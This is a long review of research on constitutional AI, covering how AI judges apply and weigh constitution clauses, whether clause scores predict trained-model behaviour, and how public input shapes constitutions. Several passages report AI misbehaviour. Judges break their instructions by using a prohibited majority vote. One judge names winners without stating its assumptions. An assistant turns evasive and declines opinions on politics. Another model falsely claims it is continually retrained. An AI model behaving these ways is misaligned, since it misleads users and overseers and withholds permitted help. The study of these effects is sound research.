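It is harder to find out how an AI judge combines clauses. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, isolated this step by telling judges which response was better on each of five criteria. Judges could name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and the instructions explicitly ruled out weights and majority voting. Six models, run without a reasoning step, made no errors when the criteria did not conflict, but wrongly named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where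 they did, depending on the model.

Many of these choices changed when the researchers swapped the two responses. The 577 choices across all the models that stayed the same always went to the response that was better on more criteria, so the judges had in effect used the majority vote that the instructions prohibited. Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements.

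Reasoning does not help if the instructions have no rule for conflicts, and a plain list of clauses has no such rule. When Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol the actual responses but did not specify how to weigh the trade-offs, it named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts. In 119 of those, it did not mention the assumption behind its choice. A judge that labels training data usually has to answer A or B, so it must make an assumption like this whenever clauses conflict. A clause that loses most of these conflicts can have high accuracy and still rarely affect a label.

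Judges also differ in how closely their verdicts follow the criteria. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), the best formula for predicting a judge's overall verdicts from its own scores on the separate criteria explained 74% of the variation for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, but scores on single criteria would be a poor guide to DeepSeek-R1-32B's labels.

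### A different model applies the clause

The votes also depend on which model is the annotator. To measure this, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of their six models and had every model apply all 60.

| | Agree on whether the principle applies | Agree on the vote, if both say it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, original principles | 82.8 ± 1.1% | 72.2 ± 2.0% |
| Two models, ICAI+ principles | 80.9 ± 1.1% | 73.0 ± 2.1% |
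| One model, repeated runs | 87.0 ± 2.1% | 80.5 ± 3.2% |

Two models chose different responses in more than a quarter of the cases where both considered the principle relevant. Much of this disagreement is noise, since a single model contradicted itself on about a fifth of its votes, even at temperature zero. If each model has a settled vote on every pair and departs from it at random, always at the same rate, then the settled votes of two models differ in about 14% of cases. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for a good part of the disagreement. It agreed with each of the others on only 65% to 67% of votes, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o agreed on 80%.

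The rewriting in ICAI+ did not solve this problem. It made principles more precise but also longer and more complicated, and models agreed slightly less often on when the principles applied.

The models also discovered different principles. On PRISM, the constitutions from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of the test labels. DeepSeek's list was partly about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o-mini's had more about practical advice and inviting the user to say more. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair to show that similarly accurate constitutions can describe quite different preferences.

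More worryingly, a judge may hardly respond to a clause's meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing what each criterion asked for and leaving the response unchanged. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases in the Gemma set and 32.2% in the LLaMA set. The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some responses could fail both versions of a criterion. But if a judge gives the same verdict on a clause and its reverse, the clause's score mostly measures the judge's own preferences.

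Scores that come from marking one response at a time also depend on how strict the judge is. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three judges marked the same responses from 14 models against the same criteria. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. That 6.9-point gap between judges is larger than the 1.8-point difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 when the judges' scores are averaged. Strictness matters less for preference pairs, because a judge that is equally hard on both responses can still pick the same winner as a more lenient judge.

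The best evidence that criteria can transfer comes from *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), which trained a bank of criteria with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and then gave the unchanged bank to four other models. Average accuracy across all five judges was 80.6%, compared with 57.4% without criteria, and the bank was the best option for every judge. The gain is large, but the judges started close to chance on this benchmark and had plenty of room to improve. The result also does not show that each criterion kept its score, because a few criteria could change their votes under a new judge without much effect on the bank's total.

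### Same attributes, different weights

Even judges that agree about each clause may combine the clauses differently. In *JudgeProfile*, 21 models compared 50,013 response pairs on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy, and separately chose an overall winner. The main analysis excluded two small models that picked whichever response came second about 80% of the time. When two of the remaining 19 models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons.

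That is well above the 72% that Clifford and colleagues found for votes on principles, but the two figures are not comparable because *JudgeProfile* counts a comparison only if both models gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. Only about 30% of comparisons met this condition. When each pair was read only once, models agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons, close to Clifford and colleagues' figure and no better than the models' agreement on the overall winner (76.7%).

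Agreement also depended heavily on the attribute. When two models chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, even with the filter. A clause about accuracy is therefore less likely than one about harm to keep its score under a new judge, at least on pairs where both judges see a clear difference.

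To study the weights separately, the researchers used the majority view's attribute comparisons for every judge and fitted the weights that best predicted each judge's own verdicts. The average correlation between two judges' weights was 0.575. Each judge's weights were much more consistent across two halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.87 to 0.95, so the differences between judges are mostly real. For example, correctness affected Gemma-4-31B's verdicts less than following instructions did, and Gemma-3-27B's less than empathy did.

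With human raters too, how well ratings of individual qualities predict an overall choice depends on who gives the ratings. Pan and colleagues used data in which several people rated each pair of responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. A fixed rule applied to a person's own ratings contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When applied to the average of three other people's ratings, the same rule contradicted that choice in 28.8% of the same cases. Better rules for combining clauses cannot fix a disagreement about which response is more helpful or truthful.

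### What a score has to name

The choice of dataset can reverse a score. In *JudgeProfile*, picking the more verbose response matched 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset with AI labels, but only 27% of those in PPE Best-of-K, which takes its labels from benchmarks.

Researchers therefore need to report a clause's score with the dataset, the judge model, the executor and the other clauses in the list. Published reports often include only the first two. Findeis and colleagues, for instance, scored their principle about overly long responses on three datasets with GPT-4o-mini. Those scores help find biases in the data, but a designer can't use them to predict what the clause would do in a constitution of 30 clauses, because no executor combined its votes with those of other clauses.

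For that purpose, the designer needs a clause ablation with the same list, judge and executor that will produce the training data. The test is also worth repeating with a second judge model and with a majority vote. This need not be expensive, since the experiments that Clifford and colleagues report cost about $250 in model fees. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging the pairs whose labels change and having people revise the principles involved. If the judges disagree about what a clause means, it needs clearer wording. If they agree on the meaning but still choose different responses, the constitution probably needs to state which clause takes priority.

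## Do scores on labels predict how a trained model behaves?

A label score predicts a trained model's behaviour only if the clause's effect on the labels survives training. Researchers have hardly tested this for single clauses. Kyrychenko and colleagues checked their principles again after training, and their models did worst on the kind of principle that had agreed best with human choices. The study's figures suggest that the clauses contributed little to this result, so it is weak evidence that label scores mislead designers.

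### How training can lose a clause's effect

A clause affects the trained model through several steps, and its effect can shrink at each one. The judge has to apply the clause to pairs where it matters. The forum post *Contextual Constitutional AI* points out that not every principle is relevant to every prompt, so when clauses are drawn at random, many draws pick a clause that doesn't matter for the pair.

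The two responses also have to differ in the respect that the clause concerns. A clause about power, for example, can't help a judge choose between two answers that show equally little desire for power. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained three preference models with the same prompts, principles and judge, and varied only the model that wrote the responses. Responses from a model with 6.4 billion parameters consistently gave better results than responses from models with 22 or 175 billion, possibly because the small model's answers were more varied.

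A constitution can also change the training data but barely change the model, depending on the training method. *Reflect* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on data generated with a constitution, then rated how well its answers followed that constitution. The original model averaged 1.68. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, raised the average to only 1.70, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 4.60.

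Reinforcement learning can even reverse the effect if it goes on too long. Kundu and colleagues trained one assistant only on a fixed set of labels about what is good for humanity, with no data on helpfulness. It was at its best after about 250 steps and then became evasive. Its harmfulness score on an automatic measure kept falling, but crowdworkers instructed to penalise evasion eventually rated it as worse.

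### Training on 58 clauses or 15

Kyrychenko and colleagues used a version of Llama-3-8B that had already had some preference training as their baseline. They trained two models from it on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. For one model, they drew clauses at random from all 58 of Anthropic's principles, which gave about 194 conversations per clause, and for the other they drew only from the 15 principles that graph analysis had selected, which gave about 749.

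Both models learned through odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). If $y_w$ is the response that the judge chose and $y_l$ is the other one, ORPO minimises

$$-\log P(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)},$$

where $P(y)$ is the probability the model gives to a response, adjusted for length, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The second term teaches the model to prefer one response to the other. The first teaches it to imitate the chosen response, including features that have nothing to do with the clause.

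Training clearly changed the models' behaviour:

| Test | 58 clauses | 15 clauses | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.560 |
| Resisting misuse | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
| General knowledge | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Mathematics | 0.492 | 0.484 | 0.460 |

The model trained with the short list did about as well as the one trained with the long list, and better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. But the researchers trained only one model with each list, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of that lead.

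A check of individual principles used the models' answers to 300 questions from the harmlessness test data. For each of the 58 principles, Llama-3-8B chose whether the baseline's or the trained model's answer fit the principle better. The win rate is the share of questions on which it chose the trained model's answer, so 50% means no change. The average win rate was 45.5% for the 58-clause model and 45.9% for the 15-clause model. On average, training on the principles did not make the answers fit them better, as judged by Llama-3-8B, and may have made them fit slightly worse.

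The paper lists the principles with the ten highest and ten lowest win rates, including these:

| Choose the response that... | Among the 15? | 58-clause model | 15-clause model |
|---|---|---|---|
| is least threatening or aggressive | Yes | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| avoids giving medical advice | No | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| makes the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user | No | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| is most harmless, helpful, and honest | No | 57.7% | 58.0% |
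| respects the user's rights to work, education, healthcare and so on | No | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| is the most helpful, honest, and harmless | No | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| answers in a friendly and socially acceptable way | No | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| puts humanity's good before the assistant's interests | Yes | 24.7% | 24.3% |

Eight of the ten highest win rates belong to the group about neutrality and caution, which had agreed least with human choices before training, and six of the ten lowest belong to the group about ethics and rights, which had agreed most. The principle about the user's rights had tied for the best score on harmlessness conversations, but the trained models lost to the baseline on it about two-thirds of the time. The principle about medical advice had one of the lowest scores before training and one of the highest win rates afterwards. Each win rate has a margin of error of about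 five or six points.

### Explaining the reversal

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear rules about actions more easily than abstract ideals because models cannot adapt a rule to context as people do. Their classification does not support the claim about actions. Eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates describe traits rather than behaviours, and half of the ten with the lowest win rates describe behaviours.

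Their explanation also depends on the models having learned the principles from training, but the 15-clause model did just as well on principles that its constitution did not contain. Ten of the 20 listed principles were missing from the short list, and their average win rate was 45.2% for the model trained with them and 45.3% for the model trained without them. For the ten principles in both lists, the average rose only from 43.6% to 44.7% with the short list, although each had guided nearly four times as many labels. No listed principle's win rate differed by more than six points between the two models, while the highest and lowest win rates were about 40 points apart.

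These are only the most extreme of the 58 principles. The 15 were meant to represent the rest, so some of the omitted principles may have had an effect through similar clauses. Still, the large differences between principles must come mainly from something both models shared, such as the data, the training method, the baseline or the judge.

The data and the training method could have changed the style of the answers. Both models learned to imitate responses from a harmlessness dataset, which came from language models of 2022 or earlier. If this made their answers shorter or blander, they would contain less that could offend anyone or pass for medical advice. Such answers would win under negatively worded clauses, which favor the answer with the least of something bad, and lose under positively worded clauses, which favor the answer with the most of something good. This fits the results,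 since eight of the ten highest win rates are for negatively worded clauses and eight of the ten lowest are for positively worded ones. But the models did not simply learn to refuse, because their scores for excessive caution improved.

The judge is another likely cause. "Most harmless, helpful, and honest" and "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" mean the same thing, yet the 58-clause model's win rates on them were 57.7% and 33.7%. The answers were the same in both cases, so the judge must have changed its choice on at least 72 of the 300 questions because of word order or some other detail unrelated to meaning. The judge was Llama-3-8B, the same model the baseline was made from. When a clause was too vague to settle a comparison, the judge's existing bias may have decided it, and that bias may have favored the baseline's answers.

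Using a judge from another model family would help test this, as would asking the same judge which answer is better without giving it any clause. Kyrychenko and colleagues report neither check. If the baseline also won most comparisons judged without a clause, a 34% win rate for the trained model would not show that it had failed to learn a particular clause. A low win rate could also mean that the baseline already followed the principle well, leaving little room for improvement.

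### One general principle against several specific ones

The earlier experiment by Kundu and colleagues better isolates the effect of a constitution, though not of a single clause. The researchers tested whether one general principle could replace a detailed list. They wrote four principles for each of five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. A judge used these principles to label pairs of answers to questions about the traits, then labelled the same pairs using nine versions of the instruction to choose the response that is best for humanity. The researchers trained a preference model with 175 billion parameters on each set of labels, so the two models differed only in their constitution.

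The general principle worked nearly as well as the specific ones on several of the nine tests for such traits. It did poorly on a stated desire for a separate identity, where its preference model picked the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because a model's identity has little obvious connection to the good of humanity. It did better than the specific ones on two broader tests, which included ordinary harmful answers. Specific clauses therefore gave more control over the traits they named but generalised less well. The general principle seemed to work only in the largest model, not in one with 52 billion parameters.

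Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants with reinforcement learning, one using the general principle and human labels for helpfulness, and another using the original constitutional method. Crowdworkers found the first about as helpful as the second and nearly as harmless, and it was less likely to express a desire for power or survival. This comparison is less informative about the clauses because the two preference models were also trained on different prompts and responses.

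The assistant trained on the general principle also stopped giving opinions on politics and religion. For example, it declined to say whether society should welcome immigrants, although none of the clauses it was trained on mentions politics. A label score would miss this kind of effect, because it covers only the pairs the researcher chose to label.

### Compliance with a public constitution

A model can also comply with a clause that wasn't used to train it. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on human preferences from PRISM and varied whose preferences counted. One model learned from all 1,394 raters. Another learned from the same raters, each weighted by their chance of being chosen for a panel that resembled the US adult population. A third learned only from one such panel of 145 people.

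The researchers then tested the models on a 75-clause constitution written from public proposals. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the answers of five models, including the untrained one and one trained on PRISM's US sample. It ranked each set of answers five times, for 15,000 rankings. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the one trained on all raters lost to the panel's model in 61.8% of comparisons and to the weighted model in 52.0%.

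The researchers used the constitution only for testing, so none of its 75 clauses can have caused these differences. Their method measures how well a model's answers fit a clause, but the answers may fit because of the model's earlier training, its human preference data or another clause.

The study also reports only totals, not results for each clause. With 40 questions per clause, a single clause's win rate would have a margin of error of about 15 points, far too wide to detect a difference such as 52% versus 50%. The published confidence intervals reflect variation between rankings, not between training runs. However, the five models ranked in the same order at all three model sizes, so the order is less likely to be due to chance.

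### Training with and without one clause

To isolate a clause's effect, a researcher would need to train matched models with and without it:

1. Collect one set of prompts and response pairs, and have the same judge label them twice. The judge uses the full constitution the first time. The second time, an irrelevant clause of similar length replaces the one under test.
2. Train several models on each set of labels from the same starting model. Each model in one group has a partner in the other with the same random seed, which fixes the order of the training examples.
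3. Give all the models new prompts, including some on which the clause matters and some on which it should not.
4. Have people, or a judge from another model family, rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Let $b(C, s)$ be the share of answers that comply with clause $k$ after training with constitution $C$ and seed $s$, and let $C_{-k}$ be the constitution with the irrelevant clause in its place. With $S$ seeds, the estimated effect is

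$$\hat\Delta_k = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\bigl[b(C,s) - b(C_{-k},s)\bigr].$$

Several seeds are necessary because training varies from run to run. In an experiment with 150 small models, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026) attributed 19% of the variation in one safety measure to the seed used after pretraining. A single pair of models could easily differ because of the seed alone.

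The number of runs needed depends on the size of the clause's effect relative to the standard deviation between runs. The table shows how many runs give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, ignoring any benefit from matching the seeds. Tests of different clauses can share the runs that use the full constitution.

| Size of the effect | Runs per constitution | Total for one clause | Total for 75 clauses |
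|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the spread between runs | 6 | 12 | 456 |
| Equal to the spread | 17 | 34 | 1,292 |
| Half the spread | 64 | 128 | 4,864 |

Sana and colleagues trained their models on a single H200 graphics processor. If, for illustration, a run took ten hours and the processor cost $3 an hour, 34 runs would cost about $1,000 and 1,292 runs about $39,000, plus the cost of labelling and testing. A small laboratory could therefore test a few clauses on an 8-billion-parameter model. Testing a leading commercial model would cost far more, and a result from a small model might not apply to the larger one.

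Many clauses probably have effects too small to detect by comparing trained models. If a judge draws from 58 clauses at random, replacing one might change only about 65 of the 11,230 labels in a training set. It therefore makes sense to ablate the clause and check the labels first. If the ablation changes no more labels than relabeling with the same constitution would, there is little point in training models to look for a difference. However, in the original constitutional method, clauses also guide the revisions that a model learns from before any preference labels exist, and a label ablation cannot measure that influence.

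### Experiments that come close

*Prompting Test-Time Scaling Is A Strong LLM Reasoning Data Augmentation* (2025) has almost the right design for answering this question. It fine-tuned separate models with each of four "principles" alone and with each one removed. But these principles are ways of phrasing a reasoning problem, such as promising a reward for the right answer, not rules for choosing between responses. Removing one also cut the training set by a quarter, to 270 examples, so the principle's effect is mixed with the effect of having less data.

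Other studies give a model a separate reward for each criterion and then remove one. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) reports that removing either of two rewards lowered all three measured qualities. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports a similar overlap in a language task, where a model rewarded only for combining parts identified them about as well as a model rewarded for identifying them. If clauses behave in the same way, testing a clause only on its own subject will miss part of its effect.

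The closest experiment with an actual constitution is in *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2025). They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to answer questions about mental health, using four clauses. In one version, all four clauses were specific, and one of them was about including the number of a crisis line. In another, all four were vague. A mixed version replaced the two specific clauses about professional help and crisis resources with their vague counterparts. Evaluators scored answers to 100 questions on five guidelines, for a maximum of 50 points.

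| Measure | No constitution | All vague | Mixed | All specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 13.74 | 18.29 | 19.45 | 24.08 |
| Response in critical situations | 1.06 | 1.78 | 1.25 | 2.69 |
| Providing crisis resources | 1.13 | 1.58 | 2.23 | 2.91 |

Replacing two of the four specific clauses with vague ones removed 80% of the total advantage over the all-vague version. Those two clauses may have mattered most, or all four may have worked better together. But the mixed version did worse than the all-vague version in critical situations, even though the only difference was that two of its clauses were more specific. Lyu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so this result and some of the 80% may be chance variation. They also used the clauses to revise answers as well as to label pairs, so the improvement cannot be credited to the labels alone.

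## Do people endorse the clauses that score well?

All the scores so far come from people's choices between responses. A clause can score well without anyone having read it, and people who did read it might not want an AI to follow it. Two projects have asked people about the rules themselves, one by vote and the other by survey. Very little published work compares those opinions with label scores.

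### How the public wrote 75 clauses

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, built a constitution from public input. They recruited 1,002 US adults, a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. They did not sample by race because the survey company did not track it. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted more spam.

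The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

The researchers then removed statements that were duplicates, nonsense, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, though they rewrote some instead. They treated a statement as irrelevant if a constitution could not make the model comply with it. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" for this reason. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

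To choose among these, Huang and colleagues ranked them by group-aware consensus (GAC). Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, in this case one of 708 people and one of 386. The score of a statement $s$ is the product, over the groups $g$, of the estimated probability that a member agrees:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

Multiplying the two groups' agreement rates gives the smaller group as much influence as the larger one. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group agree with one statement, while 75% of each group agree with another. The first statement has more supporters overall (about 79%, compared with 75%) but a lower score (0.48, compared with 0.56).

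The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the 58 clauses of Anthropic's constitution, then took public statements from the top of the ranking until they had the same number of ideas. This put the threshold at 0.723, which a statement reaches if 85% of each group agree with it. Matching the two constitutions made the resulting models easier to compare, but it also meant that the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution determined how many public statements were included. Chance probably also affected whether some statements were included. The 275 statements received at most 139 votes each on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group, so a score near the threshold has a margin of error of about 0.1.

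Some statements were left out because hardly anyone supported them, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Others were left out because the groups disagreed, including one that put the common good before individual rights and one that put individual liberty before collective welfare.

Three researchers separately merged similar statements and then resolved their disagreements. Without merging, an idea that several people had submitted would have guided more of the labels. Finally, they reworded the statements as instructions to an AI judge. They tried to change as little as possible, but turning a rule into a comparison can alter its meaning. A rule that the AI should always identify itself as an AI became a clause favouring the response that "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI".

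The finished constitution has 75 clauses and shares about half its concepts with Anthropic's. It emphasises objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's does, and over half of its clauses describe what a response should do rather than what it should avoid. Some clauses are very vague, such as those favouring the response that is "most worthwhile" or "more convenient". Votes were the only score used to select clauses, and the paper describes no test of any single clause on preference pairs.

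### A model trained on the public's clauses

Huang and colleagues trained one model with the public constitution and another with Anthropic's, using the original constitutional method and the same data, settings and random seeds for both.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
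| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores summarise how often human raters preferred each model, with Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2 set at zero. The 22-point gap in harmlessness favours Anthropic's constitution and corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The researchers call it only just statistically significant. (Their table labels this row "harmfulness", but their text treats it as harmlessness.)

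The clearest advantage of the public constitution was on BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which one of the constitution's clauses mentions. But on a survey of political opinions, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often.

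None of these differences can be credited to a particular clause. If the judge drew evenly from the 75 clauses, each guided about 1.3% of the harmlessness labels. There was also only one training run per constitution, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of how well a model followed its principles.

Their examples do suggest that some clauses had effects the voters may not have intended. The public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, while the other model told one. The public constitution has a clause favouring the response that is "least scary", which its supporters may have meant as a rule about how the AI itself should behave. Another clause favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed that its creators were constantly training it on new datasets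 and that more data made it smarter. The other model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. The researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these cases don't show how common such effects are.

### Comparing votes with label scores

Kyrychenko and colleagues tested 40 statements from this vote, the 20 with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. Their scores could have shown whether popular clauses also predict people's choices between responses, but the paper reports only one of them. The clause against financial advice, from the second group, scored 51.3%, which was among the three lowest scores. The paper reports no average for either group and no correlation between votes and scores.

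One unpopular clause with a low score is very weak evidence that unpopular clauses tend to score low. The other two clauses in the bottom three came from Anthropic's constitution, not from the vote. None of the 20 most popular statements is among the nine top scorers that the paper names (three overall, three for harmlessness and three for helpfulness), but with 185 principles in total, only about one would be expected there by chance.

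The network analysis also put popular and unpopular statements in the same factor, so the judge's choices did not separate the statements the way the vote did.

The 20 statements with the most disagreement are also a poor sample of what the public rejects. At least eight of them closely match seed statements that Huang and colleagues had written, several of which they had marked as potentially controversial. A statement can also make the list without most people opposing it. The list includes clauses about supporting democracy and never endorsing conspiracy theories.

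A better comparison would score all 275 statements that people voted on. Huang and colleagues have released the votes. Scoring every statement on the same 1,800 conversations would take 495,000 short judge calls, about 1.5 times as many as Kyrychenko and colleagues made.

### Two arguments against relying on choices alone

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, argue that choices between responses are not enough to work out what people want from an AI. They illustrate this with a pair from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explain their choices. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The first response apologises for not speaking the user's language and asks for the problem in English. The second, which the annotator slightly preferred, is longer, repeats the two unknown words and asks for more context.

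A language model that saw only the choice might propose a clause in favour of detail. But the annotator objected to the tone, writing that the first response seemed "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive. The same choice therefore supports quite different clauses, and counting votes cannot show which one the annotator had in mind. In another of the paper's examples, the obvious guess would be right, because the annotator preferred the longer response for its structure and detail.

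The second argument is that a rule can be important to people and still rarely distinguish one response from another. Both answers to the flurk question are harmless and reasonably polite, so the choice between them cannot show whether the annotator cares about dangerous advice or racist language. This happens when models already follow a rule in nearly all their responses, or when the rule covers rare but serious situations.

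To support this argument, Bell and colleagues counted keywords in HelpSteer2's written reasons and in PRISM, where participants described the values an AI should follow before talking to any model. Words about fairness appeared in 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 11.5% of the PRISM descriptions, words about safety in 2.5% and 10.7%, and words about tone in 3.6% and 25.5%. Only words about directness were more common in HelpSteer2, at 14.2% compared with 8.3%. These differences fit the argument, but the two groups answered different questions. People asked to describe an AI's values would probably mention fairness more often than people asked to explain a choice, even if both had seen the same responses.

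### Scoring reasons and values

The researchers' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, draws half of its clauses from each source. For the first half, GPT-4.1-mini turns the annotators' reasons into general principles. An algorithm groups similar ones, and GPT-4.1 summarises the five closest to the centre of each group. An AI judge then votes on the preference pairs with each summary, as in inverse constitutional AI. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ incorrect votes, the score is

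$$\text{smoothed accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_- + 9}.$$

The added 9 stops a clause from ranking first because of a few lucky votes. A clause that applies to two pairs and gets both right scores 0.18 instead of 1. Suppose one clause applies to all 1,000 pairs in a dataset and gets 60% of them right. A second clause that is always right would rank above it if it applied to just 14 pairs. The 10% cutoff in inverse constitutional AI would exclude the second clause unless it applied to at least 100 pairs.

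The second half comes from the PRISM descriptions. GPT-4.1 splits each description into separate principles, and a clustering method designed for fairness groups them so that minority concerns keep some representation. These principles have no preference pairs to predict, so the researchers rank the groups by the average squared distance between their members' embeddings, treating closeness as a rough proxy for consensus.

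How tightly a group clusters is a very rough measure of public support. Three people who happen to use the same words form a tighter group than 200 people who make the same point in different ways. Small groups may also have a statistical advantage. If distance is measured from a group's own average, three randomly chosen principles will look about a third closer together than a large sample from the same population. Bell and colleagues warn against reading either score as a sign of public support, because the people whose words they used never saw the finished principles.

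### People preferred the list, but not its clauses

The final grounded constitution took the top five clauses from each source. For comparison, the researchers ran inverse constitutional AI on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, without the written reasons, and took ten clauses from it. All ten concern style and helpfulness, and several are near-duplicates, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Provide detailed informative content about the topic". The grounded constitution also has clauses about factual accuracy, impartiality and avoiding false or harmful information.

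Fifty-one US adults recruited through Prolific compared the two constitutions. They said which they preferred for themselves and for governing AI used by the US population. They also judged which was better grounded in ethics, which a diverse community could more reasonably accept (consensus), and which had fewer internal contradictions (coherence).

| Question | Grounded | Inverse | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
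| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI in the US | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Consensus | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |

The sample is small, but a lead of 41 to 10 is far too large to be due to chance. When participants explained their preferences, they mentioned factual accuracy most often, in about 36% of answers. The paper also says that participants favoured the grounded constitution in all 70 answers where they valued safety, ethics or fairness, but its table of themes allows for at most 48 such answers. In half of the 20 answers that favoured the inverse constitution, participants expected it to produce more direct responses.

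Another 50 people each rated three individual clauses from each list on a five-point scale, without seeing the full constitutions. The inverse clauses scored slightly higher than the grounded clauses on all nine questions, although the researchers considered only the fairness difference statistically significant. Average personal agreement was 4.57 for the inverse clauses and 4.44 for the grounded clauses, and the averages for moral grounding were 3.96 and 3.90. The clause on factual accuracy ranked tenth of the 20, even though accuracy was the most common reason for preferring the grounded list.

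Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that a failure to mention harm becomes obvious only when people compare a full list that never mentions it with one that does. Almost everyone agrees that an AI should give helpful, relevant information, and a person who sees that clause alone has no reason to mark it down for leaving out harm. The ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for differences.

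The survey supports the second argument better than the first. Participants mostly praised the grounded constitution for accuracy, safety, ethics and fairness. Its clauses on those topics seem to come mainly from the PRISM descriptions, not from annotators' reasons, and inverse constitutional AI had no access to those descriptions. Unsurprisingly, people preferred a list based partly on what other people had said they wanted. To find out whether written reasons help, the researchers would need to compare the inverse constitution with one based only on reasons.

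### Small benchmark differences, large behavioural ones

Bell and colleagues then trained a Mistral-7B model with each constitution. Each model learned first from revised answers and then from about 4,000 preference pairs, which GPT-4.1-mini labelled using one randomly drawn clause at a time. On the general knowledge test MMLU, the grounded model scored 62.4% and the inverse model 62.1%, a difference smaller than the standard error. On the bias test BBQ, their accuracy was 42.3% and 42.7%, respectively, and their bias scores were nearly identical. Unlike the public constitution, the grounded one did not measurably reduce bias.

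The models differed much more on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the grounded model's answers and 37% of the inverse model's. They found attempts to reduce harm or redirect the user in 75% of the grounded model's answers and 37% of the inverse model's. Differences this large are unlikely to come from the choice of prompts, but the researchers tagged the answers themselves and do not report hiding which model wrote each one. Some tags are also debatable. When asked for a fake news article about Samsung, the inverse model described a false rumour about a waterproof phone and repeatedly warned readers not to believe it. The researchers tagged this answer as both harmful and misinformation.

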